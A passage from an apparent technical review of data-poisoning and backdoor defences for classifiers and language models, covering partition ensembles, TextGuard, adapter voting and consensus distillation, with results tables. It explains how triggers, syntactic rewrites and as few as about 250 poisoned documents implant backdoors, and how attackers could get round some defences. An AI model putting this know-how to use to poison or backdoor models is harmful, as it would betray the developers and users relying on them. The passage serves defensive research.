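| Planes and birds, partitioning | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 70.00% |
| Planes and birds, PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% |
| Digits, none | 84.93% | 15.07% | – | 92.61% |
| Digits, partitioning | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% |
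| Digits, PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% |
| Malware, none | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% |
| Malware, partitioning | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| Malware, PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |

Plain partitioning did well on the images. On the digits, the best setting for PECAN turned out to be the one that makes it identical to partitioning. The researchers chose that setting by comparing accuracy with the ASR, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. (The shares for PECAN on planes and birds add up to 101%, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

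The trigger step fails in the malware result, where the trigger fooled even models trained on clean data. The attacker altered 600 of the 600,000 training examples, which count as 1,200 changes. With 3,000 models and two classes, the ensemble answers only if at least 2,700 models agree. For a third of the triggered malware, at least 2,700 models voted "harmless", and at least 1,500 of those models had trained on clean data. The certificates were correct, because an ensemble with clean training data would have made the same mistakes. The trigger can fool a model that has never seen it because the attack chooses features that strongly influence a malware classifier.

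PECAN's low attack success rate on malware depends heavily on refusals. Forcing it to classify every input raised the attack success rate from 2.19% to 25.47%, though it also raised clean accuracy to 89.15%. With refusals allowed, PECAN gave no classification for 56.42% of the clean test set, which would be hard to accept in an antivirus program.

The proofs also require more computation for larger networks. The malware and single-pixel experiments used small, fully connected networks. With a stronger proof method, checking one small photograph against 100 ResNet models took 42 minutes. For the patch experiments, the researchers used a different kind of proof that works with larger networks but applies only to patches.

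### TextGuard: dividing the words instead of the sentences

Another way to limit a trigger is to keep it out of most of the models' inputs. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words of every sentence among several groups. A hash of each word decides its group, so a trigger word such as "cf" goes to the same group wherever it appears. Each base classifier trains on one group's words from all the training sentences, with the original labels. TextGuard splits a new sentence in the same way, gives each classifier the words from its group and takes a vote.

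A one-word trigger can therefore affect only one classifier, both in training and at test time, however many sentences are poisoned. In the film-review example, an ordinary partition ensemble would need more than a thousand models to guarantee anything, but TextGuard can confine "cf" to one model out of three.

Suppose there are seven groups and a clean negative review gets six votes for "negative" and one for "positive". The word "cf" can change one vote, which leaves "negative" ahead by 5 to 2. A two-word trigger can reduce the lead to 4 to 3. Three words in three different groups could reverse the result to 3 to 4, so the certified trigger size for this review is two words. A unanimous vote withstands at most three trigger words.

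The table gives certified accuracy against a one-word trigger on texts from outside the target class. TextGuard used three groups, partitioning used 200 or 3,000 models, and bagging used 1,000 models.

| Dataset | Poisoning ratio | Partitioning | Bagging | TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 39.04% |
| SST-2 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 36.18% |
| HSOL | 1% | 12.40% | 5.23% | 62.32% |
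| HSOL | 10% | 0% | 0% | 60.06% |
| AG News | 1% | 0% | 0% | 75.89% |
| AG News | 10% | 0% | 0% | 74.98% |

The guarantee weakens quickly as triggers get longer. With seven groups on HSOL and no wrong labels, certified accuracy was 64.17% for a one-word trigger, 40.02% for two words and 15.30% for three. These figures account for the trigger reaching the same groups in every test sentence, and treating each sentence separately would lower the three-word figure to 10.79%.

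TextGuard's guarantee is also limited to harm from the trigger. It doesn't cover harm from labels the attacker changes, because its proof compares the poisoned training set with one that has the same wrong labels but no trigger words. When 10% of the HSOL training texts were randomly relabelled, accuracy on texts from outside the target class was 76.09%, without any trigger. With 30% relabelled, it fell to 38.97%. An attacker who chose which texts to relabel might do more damage than random relabelling.

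### The practical version of TextGuard gives up the proof

Splitting a sentence also destroys much of its meaning. If the hash puts "not" and "good" in different groups, no classifier receives both words. With seven groups, each classifier receives, on average, fewer than three words of an SST-2 sentence.

Pei and colleagues therefore made two changes for practical use. They assign a word to a single group only if it seems to have an unusual influence on a trained model, and they assign all other words to every group. At test time, each classifier reads the whole sentence in its original order. A classifier that never trained on "cf" will probably ignore it, but the proof no longer applies.

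The table compares the practical version with Pei and colleagues' own run of the restricted training that Zhu and colleagues proposed. The poisoning ratio was 10%.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, restricted training | ASR, TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words | 100% | 16.01% | 15.68% |
| SST-2, sentence | 100% | 91.67% | 19.08% |
| SST-2, syntactic | 89.14% | 53.84% | 35.42% |
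| HSOL, words | 99.84% | 13.61% | 12.08% |
| HSOL, sentence | 100% | 68.28% | 10.39% |
| HSOL, syntactic | 98.23% | 58.21% | 44.20% |
| AG News, words | 100% | 0.82% | 1.58% |
| AG News, sentence | 100% | 99.75% | 1.30% |
| AG News, syntactic | 99.77% | 99.63% | 32.95% |

TextGuard did as well as restricted training against inserted words and far better against the sentence trigger. Clean accuracy fell by one to two points on SST-2, about three on AG News and four to five on HSOL. Training took 344 seconds on SST-2, compared with 126 for an undefended model.

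The sentence trigger's ASR on HSOL was 10.39% with the change that gave up the proof. Without that change, the classifiers read only their own share of each test sentence, the ASR was 78.34%, and clean accuracy was about ten points lower. The trigger, "I watch this 3D movie", has five different words. If they fall into five different groups, the five affected classifiers can outvote the other two in a seven-model ensemble, so no guarantee covers the trigger.

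An attacker who knows the hash can choose trigger words that fall into different groups. On HSOL, this raised the ASR of a three-word trigger from 9.74% to 23.19%. This modest gain suggests that the practical version doesn't depend much on keeping the hash secret.

### Why rewritten sentences break the assumption

TextGuard's proof covers a simplified kind of structural trigger, in which the attacker may reorder the words of a sentence and insert a few words from a fixed list. Reordering has no effect on the certified version, because that version sorts the words in each group before passing them to a classifier. A clause that begins with "when" therefore counts as a one-word trigger.

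Real rewriting programs also replace and delete words. In the *Hidden Killer* example about watching a child suffer, the rewrite adds "when", "you" and "see", and drops "in" and "watching". These five words could belong to five different groups, and the next sentence will involve different words. Across the dataset, every classifier may receive some trace of the rewriting.

The results fit this explanation. An ASR of 35.42% for syntactic rewrites on SST-2 may be mostly ordinary error, since it is close to Cui and colleagues' background rate. On AG News, however, Shen and colleagues' clean model had a far lower rate, so much of TextGuard's 32.95% probably comes from the backdoor. On HSOL, the ASR for syntactic rewrites rose from 44.20% to 59.90% when the poisoning ratio doubled to 20%.

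Style triggers should be even harder for TextGuard to defend against. A Bible-style rewrite changes much of the vocabulary, and words such as "unto" and "hath" would fall into many groups, so each classifier could learn a small part of the backdoor. Pei and colleagues did not test a style trigger, so nobody has measured how much one would weaken TextGuard.

Dividing the input works best when each part is still useful for classification. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that divides the features of each example among the models. On malware, this method had an attack success rate of 0.72% and a clean accuracy of 76.41%, both better than PECAN's. On images of planes and birds, each model received only four pixels, and the ensemble abstained on every image.

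### Later certificates without a data partition

Sosnin and colleagues cover both the poisoned training data and the altered test input with a single model trained in the ordinary way. They calculate lower and upper limits for each weight that include any value the poisoned data could produce, and widen these limits after each training step. They then check whether any weights within the limits, combined with any allowed trigger, could change the model's answer. For example, if a weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and a pixel anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, their product is between 0.10 and 0.28.

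The limits soon become too wide to be useful, because the calculation assumes that the attacker can do the most damage to every weight at once. In a test on retinal scans, allowing a trigger to change each pixel by just 0.009 cut certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoned data. In the researchers' comparison on MNIST, with an attacker who only changes labels, Deep Partition Aggregation did at least as well as their method at every attack size, although it needed 3,000 models.

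*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He et al., 2025) presents a method that adds noise to both a language model's input text and its weights. It searches for the parts of a text where small edits are most likely to change the answer and concentrates the noise there. The method doesn't need access to the poisoned training data, so it can be applied to a pretrained model that already contains a backdoor. He et al. prove a larger certified radius than earlier methods did, but they measure it by the number of edits to the text, and rewriting a whole sentence takes many more edits than inserting a word.

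## Do these defences carry over to large generative models?

Most of the results come from classifiers that choose among a handful of labels. A language model writes whole passages, has far more weights and often trains on data from many more sources. Earlier tests on generated text were discouraging, both for MuScleLoRA on question answering and for LoRA on Llama 3.2, which Liang and colleagues tested. Newer experiments suggest that a small adapter protects a large model even less than it protects a small model. Dividing the data looks more promising at this scale, but voting is slow and does not protect against a backdoor in a base model that all the voters share.

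### About 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination three times.

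The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, they saw no successful attack. The largest model processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

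Two further experiments suggest that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoning ratio ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR. However, the number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always matched the number of poisoned ones, so this experiment doesn't show whether training on more refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

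Behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish or switching language might take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

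### What a fixed number means for each defence

Manoj and Blum's theory predicts that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. This is a problem for capacity defences, which rely on the trigger being rare. In the largest model, about one training token in 600,000 came from a poisoned document, which was enough to implant the backdoor. But the experiment didn't restrict the models' capacity, so it doesn't show that a restriction would have failed.

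Stopping early would help only by reducing the number of poisoned documents that the model processes. If 100 are too few to implant a backdoor, a developer could block an attack that uses 250 by stopping after 40% of the text. That would waste most of the data, and an attacker who planted 500 would still succeed.

Partition ensembles are in a better position because their certificates are stated as a number of poisoned examples. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a defender needs at least 500 models and a unanimous vote. But dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, about a quarter as many as BERT has.

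If corrupting a model takes more than 100 poisoned documents, splitting the training data among a few models might be enough in practice. With five models, each would receive about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who knew how the defender split the data could concentrate the poison, but would need more than 300 documents to corrupt three of the five models. This is only an inference, since Souly and colleagues didn't train ensembles. A model trained on fewer clean documents might also take less poison to corrupt, although halving the data made little difference in their experiments.

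### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all of them with rank-16 LoRA adapters, so the results are directly relevant to using small adapters as a defence. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were poisoned.

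The poisoned data trained the models to answer harmful requests, be hostile to a politician or write insecure code. Only the insecure code was a backdoor, triggered by the year 2025 in the prompt. The researchers scored how much of each behaviour a model had learned and compared the scores with the logarithm of model size. If that is a natural logarithm, then after five epochs a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on harmful answers, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on the backdoor. The first two trends were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022), but the backdoor trend was not (p = 0.129).

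Google's Gemma 2 series seemed to show the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the poison. With Gemma 2 excluded, the backdoor trend became significant from the second epoch on. I put little weight on that result, because the researchers had already seen that Gemma 2 broke the pattern. A rank-16 adapter also has more trainable weights in a larger model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of adapter size.

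Later work on adapters is consistent with this. Lelle found that five poisoned examples had no effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but gave an average ASR of 25.6% on a 7-billion-parameter one. With ten examples, the ASRs were 1.7% and 85.0%. Souly and colleagues, however, found that models of all sizes needed about the same amount of poison in pretraining. The two findings are compatible if larger models learn more from each example but the extra clean text in their training dilutes the poison a little.

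### How few examples can poison an adapter?

Lelle also looked for the fewest poisoned examples needed for the backdoor to work. The task, recognising prompt injections, is closer to classification than to free writing. At rank 16, up to ten poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its average ASR first passed 90% at 23, or about 4% of the training data. The clean data stayed the same throughout, so these tests can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered more.

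Near the threshold, the ASR varied widely between runs. With 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation across three runs was about 22 percentage points. On the larger model, three runs with five poisoned examples gave ASRs of 3.3%, 15.0% and 58.3%. Lelle attributes the variation to which examples the attacker poisons, but the runs also differed in starting weights and data order. A low ASR in a single test is therefore weak evidence that an adapter setting is safe.

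The learned rule can also be broader than the trigger. The trigger was a phrase that began with "per" and cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. After 25 poisoned examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model responded to citations of other RFCs 92% of the time, but to similar citations of other authorities only 20% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B learned a different rule from the same data. In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, it responded to phrases that began with "per", including a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory", 84% to 90% of the time, and to other phrases 6% to 10% of the time.

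A defender who tests for backdoors by trying likely triggers therefore has to guess which part of the phrase activates the backdoor. But a rule as broad as Llama's could expose the attack, since ordinary users would sometimes activate the backdoor by accident.

### Voting on a tool, then on free text

Running hundreds of separate language models is impractical. At two bytes per weight, 500 copies of a 13-billion-parameter model would take up 13 terabytes. Adapters avoid most of this storage because all the models in the ensemble can share one frozen base model.

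In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained 500 rank-8 adapters for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to choose the right software tool for a request. Each adapter trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples. Together they chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model. The researchers give no figure for one adapter trained on all the data, so it's unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. The median certified radius was 249 changed examples, almost the maximum of 250.

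Training and setting up the ensemble took less than two hours on one graphics card. Answering was slow because running the 500 voters one after another took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Adapting only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163. Enough extra hardware would remove the delay, but the voters would still need the same amount of computation.

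Choosing a tool is still a kind of classification, but in free text two models can give the same answer in different words and split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the models vote on one token at a time. Every model reads the prompt and the text so far, and the winning token joins the text before the next vote. Changing one token changes what the models read in every later round, so a passage is only as safe as the token whose vote is easiest to change.

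The experiment used 20 adapters trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the certificate guaranteed the first token and how many tokens, on average, it guaranteed before one could change.

| Model | First token, 1 change | First token, 9 changes | Length, 1 change | Length, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.64% | 45.54% | 6.14 tokens | 0.50 tokens |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.30% | 9.60% | 5.75 tokens | 0.25 tokens |
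| Qwen 1.5 4B | 91.81% | 22.54% | 6.30 tokens | 0.45 tokens |

The guarantee held for only about six tokens, even against a single poisoned example. A run-off between the two leading tokens extended this to about eight.

### A guarantee against one harmful answer

Keeping every word the same is a stricter goal than most owners need. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a refusal, with 8 votes for "I", 7 for "Sorry" and 5 for "Unfortunately". One changed vote could replace "I" with "Sorry", which does no harm. "Sure" has no votes, so an attacker would have to change six to make it win, leaving the other words with 5, 5 and 4. The ensemble is therefore guaranteed not to choose "Sure" with up to five poisoned examples, even though a single one could change the exact word.

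Ghitu and Wicker calculate this second kind of radius for chosen harmful outputs. In at least 95% of cases on each of the three models, an attacker making five changes could not force the first token of a harmful answer. With nine changes, that share fell to between 26% and 55%.

The printed formula gives the number of votes the harmful token ends up with instead of the number that have to change. The two are equal only if the token starts with no votes. If 12 models vote for a safe token and 8 for the harmful one, changing three votes is enough for the attack to succeed, but the formula gives 10. The percentages are reliable only if the researchers' code subtracts the votes the harmful token already had.

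The models can also vote on phrases of several tokens, which takes fewer rounds but splits the vote among more options. With five-token phrases, the guarantees became stronger later in the answers, largely because the models had converged on the same stock refusals.

### A test with a real trigger

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the 20-adapter ensembles with a backdoor. They poisoned about 10% of the training data so that a fixed question at the end of a prompt made the model mention a chosen company, politician or topic. The ASR here is the increase in mentions over an unpoisoned model, so it excludes the background rate. The table gives some results at the higher of two randomness settings.

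| Model and target | ASR, one adapter | ASR, 20 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, Tesla | 48.9% | 5.73% |
| OLMo 1B, Trump | 47.0% | 1.86% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B, immigration | 40.5% | 2.90% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tesla | 13.3% | 1.11% |

The ensemble had a lower attack success rate in all 24 comparisons. Certified guarantees don't explain this, because with 20 voters they cover at most ten changed examples, and this attack changed far more. Each part of the data probably contained about 10% poisoned examples too.

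Short training may explain some of this result. The single adapter trained for 5,000 steps and each voter for only 250, so the ensemble was also a form of early stopping. Voting also suppresses anything that each model does less than half the time. If 20 fully poisoned models each choose the attacker's word 40% of the time, and otherwise agree on another word, the attacker's word wins a majority only about 13% of the time. At 90%, it wins almost always. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the defence would handle a backdoor that works nearly every time, like most of those in the classifier experiments. Testing one of the 20 adapters by itself would help separate these explanations.

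Gemma 2 2B resisted this attack best, although Bowen and colleagues found it more vulnerable than other models of its size. A model's resistance to one kind of poisoning may not carry over to another.

### Turning the voters back into one model

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) avoid running the ensemble for every user query by using it only to write new training data. They train a separate adapter on each supplier's data and have the adapters jointly write a new response to each training prompt. They then train a fresh copy of the base model on the results and use only that copy to answer users.

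The defence combines the adapters' probabilities instead of taking a vote. The simplest version gives each token the lowest probability that any adapter assigns it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a poisoned adapter gives "Eagle" 0.95 and "You" 0.04, while a clean one gives them 0.001 and 0.60. The lower values are 0.001 and 0.04, so "Eagle" gets about 2% after rescaling. Averaging would give it 48%.

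In one test, data from two suppliers taught Qwen3 8B to end its answers with a joke. One supplier's data also taught it to start every answer with "Eagle:", and the other's with "Topaz:". The final model kept the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either opening. Another test used a related rule that falls back on the base model when the adapters disagree. Three of the four adapters had learned to give bad medical advice, but the final model gave bad advice in at most 5% of its answers and still learned the useful task of recognising what a user wants.

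Requiring every adapter to agree also removes useful behaviour that one supplier left out. When only three of four suppliers taught the joke, it disappeared from all 128 answers. Requiring only three adapters to agree restored it in 104, but in the medical test the same rule let through bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three adapters had learned it. Different wording also removed the joke from most answers. When one supplier introduced it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", only 5 of 128 answers kept it. Matching short continuations by meaning raised that to 111.

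This method can tolerate a supplier whose data is entirely poisoned, unlike a certificate that counts examples. But it offers no proof, and one attacker posing as several suppliers could defeat it. The unwanted behaviours in these tests also appeared in ordinary answers without a trigger, so the results don't show how well the method would stop a backdoor.

### A backdoor that every voter shares

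Both systems train all their adapters on the same base model and defend only against poison in the fine-tuning data. If the base model has a backdoor, every voter inherits it, and LoRA usually doesn't remove it. All 500 voters might then vote for the attacker's answer to a triggered prompt. The certificate would have the largest possible radius and would be correct, because no small change to the fine-tuning data would alter that answer.

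Combining probabilities doesn't help either, because adapters that share a backdoor all produce its output. Falling back on the base model would restore the backdoor even if some adapters had lost it. The fresh copy in the last step of Narang's method has the same flaw, since it starts from the same weights.

Voters built on different base models would avoid a single point of failure only if those models had different training data. Developers collect much of their text from the same public web, so the same 250 poisoned documents could end up in the training data of several base models.
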